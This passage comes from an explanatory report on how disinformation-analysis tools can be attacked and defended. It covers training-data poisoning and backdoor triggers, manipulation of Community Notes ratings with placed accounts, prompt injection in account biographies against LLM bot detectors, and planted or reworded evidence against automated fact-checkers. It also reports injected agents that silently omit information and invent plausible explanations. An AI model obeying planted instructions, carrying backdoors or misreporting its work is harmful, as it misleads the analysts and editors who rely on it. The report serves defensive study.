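At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Commenting software could do that, although the estimate ignores spam protection that is not visible in stored pages. Text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data.

### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

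The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would protect large models because they learn from so much of it. The number of documents needed may not always be constant, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning depended on model size and how far training had progressed.

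The experiment by Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 web pages can make a language model rate the council's denial as false. Its trigger was an arbitrary string, so little in the clean text contradicted what the poisoned documents taught, whereas a political claim competes with everything else people have written on the subject. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. The main experiment is most comparable to a data void like the one around the Aldmouth reservoir, where 250 pages could be most of what a model learns about the subject.

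A disinformation campaign can easily put the trigger in front of the model, because it writes the posts that the tool analyses. An analyst would soon notice if a backdoor made the tool output gibberish, but not if it made the tool rate those posts as harmless. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that triggers planted in the initial training could survive clean later training, especially in larger models, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal them.

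Changing which side a model favours seems to be harder. Graf and colleagues planted training text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often a model gave a higher probability to sentences favouring the attacker's choice. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, this rate rose by 19 percentage points in their largest model (1.3 billion parameters). After the model was further trained to follow instructions, using clean examples, the increase was only 2.6 points. With a hundredth as much planted text, the increase was 2.3 points, so some of the remaining effect may be noise.

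Even that smaller amount, 0.001% of the about 52 billion tokens (words and word fragments) the model learned from, is 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, an attacker would need about 10,000 comments in the training data, and would have to try around 8 million pages to get them there. Graf and colleagues point out that this would be easier in a language with less text online.

The risk is greater when a tool maker trains a model further on posts that its tool has collected. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, did roughly this with Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. In the posts, this became more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers then asked models about the fires, mostly in questions that did not mention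 arson. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on text that included the posts, compared with one of 36 from models trained on neutral text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so somebody searching for the false number would have missed the other eight. In a further test, models learned the false story from the wording "arrests for arson" even when the posts gave the correct number, 24. The false posts made up 1.76% of the text in this extra training, roughly 11,000 times the share in the training text of the largest 250-document models. An outsider could not come close to that share of the whole web, but a campaign could easily write 2% of the posts that a tool collects about one city.

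### How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Labels from crowd ratings are more open to outside influence, since outsiders are supposed to supply the ratings. The best-documented system is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, which should stop one political side from getting a note shown through numbers alone. Meta has adopted the same core algorithm.

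The algorithm converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and tries to predict each one:

predicted rating = global average + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. Each viewpoint is a single number that the algorithm works out from the ratings, and it usually corresponds to political leaning. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and explains some of the rater's approval. The note term captures the approval that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint can explain. The algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large ones. X generally requires a note term above 0.40 before it shows a note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second condition,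 that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose somebody attaches a note to an accurate article about Aldmouth, wrongly stating that the council has sold the reservoir. Twenty raters have a viewpoint of −0.4, and 16 of them call the note helpful, an average of 0.8. Ten have a viewpoint of 0.4, and five of them call it helpful, an average of 0.5. The global average and every rater term are 0.17, the typical values in X's data. Ignoring the penalty for large values, the best fit is a note term of 0.31 and a note viewpoint of −0.375:

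- first group: 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.31 + (−0.4 × −0.375) = 0.80
- second group: 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.31 + (0.4 × −0.375) = 0.50

The note stays hidden because 0.31 is below 0.40. The table shows what happens if the note's supporters add more "helpful" ratings from one group or the other, with the raters' own terms held fixed.

| Ratings | First group | Second group | Helpful overall | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
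| At the start | 16 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 70% | 0.310 | No |
| 100 more from the first group | 116 of 120 | 5 of 10 | 93% | 0.393 | No |
| 6 more from the second group | 16 of 20 | 11 of 16 | 75% | 0.404 | Yes |

Six extra supporters from the opposing side help a note more than a hundred from the side that already favours it. This makes Community Notes much harder to manipulate than a simple vote, but an attacker who knows this can focus on getting a few accounts that the system places on the opposing side.

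### Making a weak note look like consensus

An account's viewpoint depends on how it has rated other notes, so an attacker can give an account a viewpoint by choosing its ratings. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated this with X's public data. They added 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, and the accounts' viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. Accounts that seem to come from opposite sides can then support the same note and create a false consensus.

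The researchers calculated how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the threshold. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a note term below the median of 0.24, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings if attackers could obtain any viewpoint from −1 to 1, and up to 7.0% did if attackers were limited to the range that the simulated accounts reached. Most of these vulnerable notes were fairly close to the threshold. Of the notes with a note term below 0.13, at most 1% needed fewer than ten extra ratings, and none of the notes that raters had clearly rejected did. The score measures agreement, so a low score does not prove that a note is false.

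Selvam and colleagues estimate that changing one note costs about $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each. The accounts must also be at least six months old. The same method works in reverse, and a handful of ratings could take down many of the notes X was showing.

A "not helpful" rating can raise the note term if the note's supporters all have similar viewpoints and the rating comes from someone with a more extreme viewpoint on the same side. The algorithm in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, and the negative rating tilts the line so that it crosses the middle of the viewpoint scale at a higher point. A defender who looked only for accounts that praise bad notes would overlook this.

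These results all concern the core algorithm, but X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. Once X starts to show a note, more people also rate it and may vote it down again. The live system is therefore harder to manipulate than the 10.7% suggests, at least for an attacker who wants to change many notes with the same accounts.

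X has since added a filter based on this research. X invites some contributors to rate a note, calculates a second score from their ratings alone, and keeps the note hidden if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can still rate any note, but they cannot choose whom X invites. If X invited 1% of raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from around $30 to around $3,000 per note. These figures are calculated, not measured in a test of the filter. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for X's sister company xAI. A government could afford $3,000 but would also have to keep a thousand accounts from being detected.

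### Suppressing good notes

Truong and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which good notes never appear. They invented 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, decided in advance how helpful each note was, and ran X's published code on about 1.84 million simulated ratings. This let them count the algorithm's mistakes, which nobody can do reliably with real notes.

The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In most conditions it failed to publish over 40% of the helpful notes, and this rose above 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones, so much of the error seems to come from too few ratings per note.

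The researchers then added hostile raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. Once about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes, even though the hostile raters were not coordinating. The algorithm has a filter that removes people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. But at about 12%, the hostile raters changed the outcomes to match their ratings, so the filter no longer removed them.

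A coordinated group could also suppress notes from only one political side. The group needed to make up about 20% of raters in a population without polarisation, but 5% could be enough when raters were polarised and tended to rate notes from their own side, or only from the other side. The suppression left a clear trace, because the proportion of targeted notes that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1% while the other side's notes were unaffected.

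These attacks need far more accounts than it takes to push through a single note. X's data from June 2025 contained 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000. But the hostile raters in the simulation were spread at random over all the notes. In a small country, or on a topic that few people rate, a much smaller group could make up 5% or even 20% of the raters. The simulation also left out most of X's newer safeguards, so the exact percentages may not apply to the live system.

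Anyone who trains a tool on Community Notes should treat a post without a visible note as unlabelled. Truong and colleagues cite research finding that only 8.3% of the notes proposed on X up to January 2025 had been published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Counting posts without a visible note as accurate would therefore mislabel many false ones. An attacker might also get a false note shown for a day. If the tool maker copies the data that day, the wrong label stays in the training set after the note disappears, as with the Wikipedia edits. X locks a note's status after two weeks, so it is safer to copy the data after that.

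### Protecting training data

A tool maker who keeps a dated copy of the training data can check later what a model learned from. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether the file has changed since. Together they stop the attack that uses expired web addresses, and six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now publish hashes. Strict checking can also reject harmless images, though. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the rest had probably only been resized or saved in another format. Tool makers can avoid this loss by storing the files themselves, where copyright and platform rules allow it.

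A hash does not help if the page was already poisoned when someone first copied it. For Wikipedia, waiting a day and applying any corrections by trusted editors would remove about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes. Planted comments can stay up for years, so waiting does little against them. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies from different dates.

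Source caps limit how many training examples can come from one account, website or network. In the example of the 50 crude bots, a cap of ten would leave 15 fakes among 50 accounts linking to the residents' site, or 30%, so the classifier would still treat such accounts as probably genuine. The cap works only if the tool maker recognises that the bots belong together, which depends on the same error-prone methods used to detect coordination.

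Another precaution is to have trusted staff check the labels on a set of posts that is never used for training. A new version of the tool that does worse on this set may have learned from bad data. But a targeted attack barely changes the overall score. If three of 1,000 trusted posts concern the reservoir, getting all three wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Comparing the old and new versions' verdicts on the same recent posts, topic by topic, is more informative. If 2% of verdicts change in general but 40% of those about the reservoir do, somebody should read the new training examples on that topic. Even this comparison will not reveal a backdoor unless the posts happen to contain its trigger.

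A tool that learns from its users' ratings can copy X's idea of asking a random sample of users to rate each verdict. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of a tool's 10,000 accounts. If anyone can rate a verdict, all 100 may do so along with 50 genuine users, which gives the attacker two thirds of the ratings. If the tool instead invites 200 accounts at random, about two will belong to the attacker. Even if both respond and only a fifth of the genuine users do, the attacker has about 5% of the ratings. The drawback is that most invitations go unanswered and ratings take longer to collect.

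After poisoning, the tool maker can return to an earlier model and retrain it without the bad examples, or try to correct the current model with true ones. Tian and Rizoiu found that correction can look more successful than it is. They trained models on false capital cities, then on the true ones. Afterwards the models favoured the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But when a fixed rule used their yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight options, it was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training on the true ones.

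Correction worked much better, with a score of 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. This result may be more relevant to outsiders, who can usually add pages but not remove accurate ones. Both results come from small experiments with a single model, and retraining from clean data is still safer for a classifier that takes a few hours to train. However, the tool maker must know when the bad examples arrived, and an attacker who spent a year planting them could force it to discard a year of good labels too. A company that rents its language model cannot retrain it, and can only switch to another model or to an earlier version that is still available.

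## Letting a language model read hostile material

An attacker who cannot influence a language model's training can still write to the model directly, because the tool gives it whatever people post. Language models extract the claims, label the clusters, classify some of the accounts and draft the report. In most of these steps, the model reads text written by the people whose behaviour it is helping to judge.

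### How a post can act as an instruction

Suppose the Aldmouth tool uses a language model to judge whether an account is genuine. The software starts with an instruction from the tool's maker, adds the account's profile and posts, and often repeats the instruction at the end. It joins these parts into a single string, and the model predicts what should come next. The model therefore receives commands and data in one stream, whereas conventional database software can send them separately, which keeps it from running a customer's name as a command. Chat models use special markers to show who wrote each part, but the markers are in the same stream, and a model learns only from examples how much weight to give them.

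Prompt injection exploits this. One of the hundred campaign accounts might add a sentence to its biography telling AI systems to classify the owner as a genuine resident. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, it returns that classification whatever the account posts. The attacker doesn't need to know which tools will read the text. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, gives the example of one email with a hidden instruction that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every AI assistant that summarises it. A public post can likewise reach every tool that monitors its topic.

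A campaign can reword its posts to sound like ordinary residents without adding any instructions for the tool's model. The model then follows its maker's instructions but reaches the wrong conclusion.

Attackers can also try to stop the model from answering at all. AI companies train their models to decline some requests, and text that triggers a refusal can stop a model from classifying the account. Attackers can also try to make the model write until it runs out of space. If the software around the model records a missing answer as "not flagged", the account passes.

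### Attacks on three small models

*Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, an August 2026 study by Nof Orenstein and Yoni Birman, tested all of these attacks. They took 1,000 bots and 1,000 genuine accounts from an older Twitter dataset and had three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) classify each account as "bot" or "human" from its profile and tweets. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

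The researchers had language models rewrite the bots' tweets in four ways, ranging from simply asking for tweets that sounded more legitimate to using a bot classifier to guide the rewriting. They also tried three kinds of injection. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Test | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | 89% | 52% |
| Rewritten tweets (range over four methods) | 81–89% | 57–64% | 51–58% |
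| Injection aimed at the verdict | 47% | 46% | 50% |
| Injection meant to provoke a refusal | 57% | 47% | 62% |
| Injection meant to cause endless output | 42% | 47% | 53% |
| No attack, about six months later | 85% | 79% | 51% |

An accuracy of 46% probably means that the detector had stopped working, rather than that it was guessing at random. Without an attack, Gemma correctly cleared 92% of the genuine accounts. If the attack did not change those verdicts, Gemma would score 46% by missing every bot. The same calculation suggests that Gemma caught at most about 2% of the bots under any of the injections. Llama caught about 2% under the endless-output injection, 12% under the one aimed at the verdict and 31% under the one meant to provoke a refusal.

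Rewriting did less damage. It hardly affected Llama when the rewriting model had examples of other accounts' tweets to work from, but a plain request to rewrite lowered Llama's accuracy to 81%. Gemma lost about a quarter of its accuracy or more under every method. Mistral was the most effective at disguising bots, although it was the worst of the three at recognising them. The attacks needed little computing power, since the researchers ran all of their experiments on one Apple computer without a separate graphics processor.

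Mistral's accuracy barely changed under attack, and sometimes rose. It looked robust only because it classified almost every account as human. Before the attack, it caught 4.5% of the bots and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the genuine accounts, so it flagged about 51 accounts out of 2,000. An attack can't do much harm to a detector that already misses about 95% of the bots. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a model as losing no accuracy under prompt injection, so buyers should ask for the true-positive rate with and without the attack.

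The drop in the last row of the table involved no attacker. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the original test about six months later, Gemma's true-positive rate had fallen from 87% to 65%. They suggest that model updates may be responsible. A downloaded model does not change by itself, so a tool maker can reduce this risk by keeping the exact version it tested, along with the software that runs it. A maker that rents its model from another company may not be able to do this, and should repeat its tests regularly.

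### Prompt injection in current models

The three models were small even when they came out in 2023 and 2024, and a tool built today could use much better ones. A large public test of prompt injection covered the generation in between. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models working as agents, which could take actions such as sending emails or editing files. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was fooled at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

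Most of the attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then receives a normal-looking summary that doesn't mention the deadline. An analyst who reads only a model's summary of 4,000 reservoir posts would be equally unable to see such an omission.

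Newer models are better at resisting attacks collected in Gray Swan's competitions. On a set of 1,804 attacks, Anthropic reports a 1.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario succeeds against Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. On an almost identical set of 1,810 attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%. The companies did not test under identical conditions, so small differences between their models mean little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that Gray Swan's automated attacker may work better against some targets than others because the company trained it against Claude models.

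Resistance to prompt injection has not improved steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings before it added safeguards, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. A tool that reads 25,000 posts may use a cheaper model than any of these. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports encouraging results for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

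Attackers who adapt to their target do far better than a fixed list of attacks. In a coding test, an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but all of its successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system can pass a request to an earlier model when a safety filter detects certain material about hacking or biology. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A tool's maker should therefore find out which model answers when a post touches on those subjects, because a campaign could in principle mention them on purpose to reach a model that is easier to manipulate.

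These results are an uncertain guide to how a model behaves when it labels posts, because the tests mostly measure whether an agent takes a clearly harmful action, such as sending private data to a stranger. A wrong label on an account is much less conspicuous, and a model that reliably refuses to leak passwords might still give some weight to instructions in an account's biography about what to conclude. The attackers in the competition also had advantages that a disinformation campaign would lack. They could see the conversation leading up to their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

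A thief needs only one successful injection to steal a file, but a campaign with a hundred accounts needs a hundred wrong verdicts to stay hidden. If injections worked 1% of the time, about one account would stay hidden, unless the operators found a wording that worked reliably and copied it to the rest. The campaign needs fewer successes if the tool puts fifty accounts into one prompt to save money, because an instruction in one biography can change the verdicts on the other forty-nine. Classifying each account in a separate request costs more, but an injection can then affect only the verdict on its own account.

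None of the injection tests measure whether rewriting can fool a model. A model that ignores every hidden command could still mistake a fake resident for a real one if the text is well written.

### Marking the text and fixing the format

The easiest defence to add is to mark where the untrusted text begins and ends, for example with tags or a random string, and to tell the model that everything inside is material to analyse. Orenstein and Birman found that such markers, called delimiters, consistently helped when combined with other defences. A random string is safer than a fixed tag because the attacker cannot guess it and write a false ending. But the model still receives the instructions and the untrusted text as a single stream, and the markers only make it more likely to treat them differently.

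A tool maker can also warn the model that someone may have tampered with the text, but some of the warnings that Orenstein and Birman tried made the detectors much worse. The table shows average accuracy over the three kinds of injection.

| Defence added to the prompt | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 47% |
| General warning | 39% | 25% |
| Warning with examples of manipulated text | 25% | 24% |
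| Warning that describes signs of manipulation | 80% | 55% |
| Known-answer check | 86% | 50% |

Half of the accounts were genuine, so a model with an accuracy of 25% must have misclassified at least half of the genuine ones, even if it missed every bot. The warnings therefore caused errors on real people too. Perhaps the models started to answer a different question, such as whether the text was suspicious. Larger models may handle the same warnings without trouble, but the result is a good reason to test any defensive wording on ordinary accounts before using it.

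The known-answer check in the last row asks the model to include a set phrase in its reply. If the phrase is missing, something in the input has probably overridden the original instructions. For Llama, the check worked very well against endless output but only moderately well, with 63% accuracy, against injections aimed at the verdict. The check would miss an injected sentence that changes the verdict but leaves the rest of the reply intact.

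Another defence is to accept only a fixed set of answers from the model, such as "bot", "human" and "cannot tell". This catches refusals and endless output, because neither matches the format. It also keeps an attacker's sentences out of the published report, which a free-text summary does not. If the answer is invalid, the software must send the account to a person or another model, since clearing it would give the attacker what they wanted. Some invalid answers will have innocent causes, for example when a resident quotes a violent threat and the model declines to read on. The format cannot stop the most important attack here, in which hostile text persuades the model to label a bot "human", because that is a valid answer.

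Companies also run separate filters that look for injected instructions before the main model acts. In Anthropic's coding test, such a filter reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. Filters are harder to use on social media because many genuine posts contain commands. People tell one another to share, boycott or ignore things, and some write mock orders to AI systems as a joke or to expose a bot.

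A tool should not treat an injected instruction as proof that the account's owner is hostile. Somebody could hide one in the ready-made protest text that circulates in Aldmouth, and the tool would then flag every resident who pasted it. It is safer to remove the instruction, classify the remaining text, and investigate its origin separately.

### Keeping the reader away from decisions

A tool maker can write defences into the prompt to change how the model responds, and can also limit what happens when those defences fail. The model that reads posts does not need to send emails, search the web, suspend accounts or change the database. If it can only return a label, an injected command to do anything else has no effect.

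Restricting a model's tools protects well against theft and sabotage but does little to prevent steering. In the scenario with the contract deadline, taking away the assistant's tools would stop it from marking the message as read, but it could still leave the deadline out of the summary, because writing the summary is its job. In disinformation analysis, the attacker usually targets the verdict, which the model still has to produce however few tools it has.

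CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, separates reading from deciding more strictly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, which the system trusts, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted material. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan step by step. It records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a security policy before every action. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections while doing about as well at the tasks.

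Suppose an Aldmouth analyst asks for a count of suspicious accounts and wants the result emailed to an editor. The privileged model plans to get a label for each account, add up the labels and send the total to the address the analyst gave. It never reads a post, so no post can add a step to the plan. A post might instruct the quarantined model to send the list of accounts somewhere else, but that model cannot send anything. Even if it returns a new address in place of a label, the interpreter can detect that the address came from a post and block its use.

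*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with sandboxing, which restricts the resources that a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can block the message based on where its contents came from. But CaMeL's interpreter is based on the programming language Python, and some of Python's features, such as types that are determined only while a program runs, make it hard to guarantee where information will flow.

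The larger gap for a disinformation-analysis tool is that CaMeL does not check whether the quarantined model's answers are right. If a bot's biography leads that model to return "human", the interpreter passes the label on, the plan runs as written, and the editor receives a wrong total. Tracking where data came from can still help. The tool could record each label as derived from the account's own text, and a rule could stop it from clearing an account on that evidence alone. It would also need evidence that the account's owner finds harder to control, such as the account's age or replies from established residents. CaMeL's tests on AgentDojo did not cover a rule like this, and old or hacked accounts would weaken it.

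### Several models and human reviewers

A tool can also use several different models, in the hope that an attack on one will not work on the others. In Orenstein and Birman's version of this defence, several models with different prompts first vote on whether an account's text looks manipulated. The system adds defensive instructions only if the vote is yes, and the detector then classifies the account.

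Averaged over Llama and Gemma, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% under the attacks, and the defence brought it back to 86%. The true-positive rate recovered from 56% to 86%, with a false-positive rate of 13%. The improvement is real but probably overestimated, because the researchers chose the models and prompts based on their performance against the same attacks. The defence may work less well against new methods that it wasn't designed for.

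The false-positive rate is a bigger obstacle in practice. It was already 13% without any attack, so the defence did not cause it. At that rate, the tool would flag about 1,290 genuine accounts in Aldmouth while catching 86 of the 100 fakes, so only 6% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

Models from different companies can share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A second model adds the most protection when it uses different evidence from the first. Fooling both a model that reads biographies and a program that examines the network of replies is harder than fooling two models that read the same biography.

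When models disagree, a person can decide, though Orenstein and Birman did not test this step. Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of Aldmouth's 10,000 accounts and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree about 1,800 accounts, which would take one reviewer 60 hours at two minutes each. They would agree on a wrong answer for another 100, which nobody would review. An account carrying an injected sentence that works on both models would also escape review. A random check of 200 accounts on which the models agree would find only two or three of the mistakes, so reviewers should also check the accounts that matter most to the finding, such as those with the largest audiences.

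An attacker can also waste the reviewers' time by writing posts that fool one model but not the other. Grouping near-identical cases and reviewing a few from each group can limit the damage.

Reviewers need to see the original material, including text an ordinary reader would not notice, before they see a model's explanation. A reviewer who reads only the explanation is relying on the model the review is supposed to check. The detector in the bot study wrote a reason for each verdict, and a model that has followed an injected instruction may produce a reason that sounds sensible. Dziemian and colleagues warn that compromised agents can invent plausible explanations for their actions.

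A post that contains no instruction but is untrue is hard for both models and careful reviewers to detect. For example, a fake resident may write that she has fished at the reservoir for thirty years and saw surveyors from the foreign company there in May. Delimiters mark her story as data, a fixed output format still allows the model to label her human, and CaMeL keeps the story from changing the plan. Even when all three work as intended, the tool may still treat her story as true. To check whether surveyors were there, it needs evidence that does not come from her or anyone working with her.

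## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

A tool would usually check the fake resident's story about the surveyors by searching the web, where her colleagues can also publish. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses its title phrase for manipulation through false information instead of hidden instructions.

### How an automated checker reaches a verdict

Suppose an editor asks the tool to check the claim that the council secretly sold the reservoir. Many current checkers work in five steps:

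1. Split the claim. A language model turns it into smaller questions, such as who owns the reservoir and what the council signed.
2. Search. The model writes queries for each question and collects pages or passages.
3. Rank the evidence. The software keeps the passages that seem most relevant, often five or ten.
4. Judge. The model reads those passages and picks a label, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".
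5. Justify. The model explains the verdict and names the evidence behind it.

The ranking step favours an attacker, because a page written to answer a specific question is highly relevant to it. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured this in programs that forecast events from news articles. A language model rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, giving fabricated articles an average of 5.8 and real ones 3.4. A stricter relevance filter increased the share of fabricated articles. One program kept up to ten articles, about four of them fabricated, while another kept at most five, almost four of them fabricated.

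Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, catalogued 53 such attacks. Of these, 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence, and two create new pairs of claim and evidence to expose shortcuts that a model learned from its training data. Liu and colleagues found published defences against only 13 of the 53, including two of the attacks on evidence. The count is a rough guide, since many of the attacks are small variations such as typing errors. But a later survey, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), still describes defences against manipulated evidence as insufficient.

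### Changing the wording of the claim

Someone who cannot plant evidence can still choose how to word a claim, and even harmless rewording can make evidence harder to find. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which rewriting claims in casual language cut the share of relevant documents that a search tool found from 90% to 72%.

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that deliberately rewords a claim to mislead a checker. It tests the claim on a stand-in checker and revises it until the verdict is wrong. The software uses rare synonyms, indirect references, true but irrelevant background and double negatives, while trying to keep the meaning the same. It might change "the Aldmouth reservoir" to "the body of water that supplies the town", which gives a search engine few specific words to match.

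The researchers then tried the reworded claims on three other checkers that search the web. They used 1,642 claims, about half of them true, so a checker that always gave the same answer would be right about 50% of the time.

| Checker | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy after rewording | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
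| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |

Older tricks, such as misspellings and lookalike letters, succeeded at most 12% of the time. Some of the new method's successes may have changed the meaning slightly, because Ou and colleagues relaxed their automatic similarity checks for the final count and had people review the doubtful cases.

A tool that checks the label of a whole cluster is less exposed than one that checks single posts, since one oddly worded post hardly affects the label. A campaign could use the odd wording in all its posts, but people are unlikely to repeat a rumour full of double negatives. Services that let anyone submit a claim are at greater risk. Ou and colleagues suggest training models on reworded claims and checking the search queries before using them, but they tested neither idea.

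### Planting evidence for each part of a claim

Splitting a claim into separate questions gives some protection against planted pages. If a campaign publishes pages saying that the council sold the reservoir, a checker that separately searches for what the council signed may still find the maintenance contract. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this protection using an older attack that targets only the claim as a whole. At the largest budget in the main test, the attack reversed 57% of a simple checker's verdicts, compared with 42% for DEFAME and 45% for InFact, which both split claims.

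Fact2Fiction gets around this by splitting the claim as well. A language model guesses the smaller questions the checker will ask, plans false answers that agree with one another, and writes short texts supporting each answer. It starts each text with a likely search query so that the checker will find it. It also reads the explanation the checker gave before the attack and aims most of the texts at the points that decided the verdict.

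He and colleagues tested the attack on claims that the checkers had already judged correctly, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim had its own collection of evidence, with an average of about 823 genuine items. The table shows how many verdicts the attack reversed, from true to false or the other way round, and how much of the evidence each checker retrieved was planted.

| Planted items per claim | DEFAME verdicts reversed | Planted share of DEFAME's evidence | InFact verdicts reversed | Planted share of InFact's evidence |
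|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 (1%) | 42% | 65% | 46% | 25% |
| About 16 (2%) | 52% | 80% | 55% | 46% |
| About 33 (4%) | 58% | 92% | 57% | 68% |
| About 66 (8%) | 64% | 95% | 60% | 83% |

Eight planted items among more than 800 were enough to make up most of the evidence DEFAME retrieved. With the same number planted, InFact retrieved three genuine items for every planted one, yet the attack still reversed almost half of its verdicts. A fact-checking system can therefore reach the wrong verdict even when most of its evidence is genuine, particularly if the planted items address the most important questions.

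The checkers' explanations helped the attacker choose those questions. When the researchers spread the eight items evenly instead, the success rate against InFact fell from 46% to 34%. When the attacker could plant the most text, the difference was only three percentage points, because there was enough to cover every question. Hiding the explanations would therefore do little against a well-funded campaign, and editors need them to find mistakes.

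The attack would be harder on the live web because a real campaign would have to get its pages indexed and ranked by a search engine, whereas He and colleagues put their texts straight into a stored collection. Their main tests also used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

Newer models have the same weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced one, two or all three with misleading ones. The models chose one of six labels for each claim, from "true" to "false" plus "uncertain". The most damaging documents were real articles with a few decisive facts changed, such as a name, a date or an amount. Averaged over both models and four checking methods, accuracy fell from 51% with no altered documents to 28% with one, 21% with two and 9% with three.

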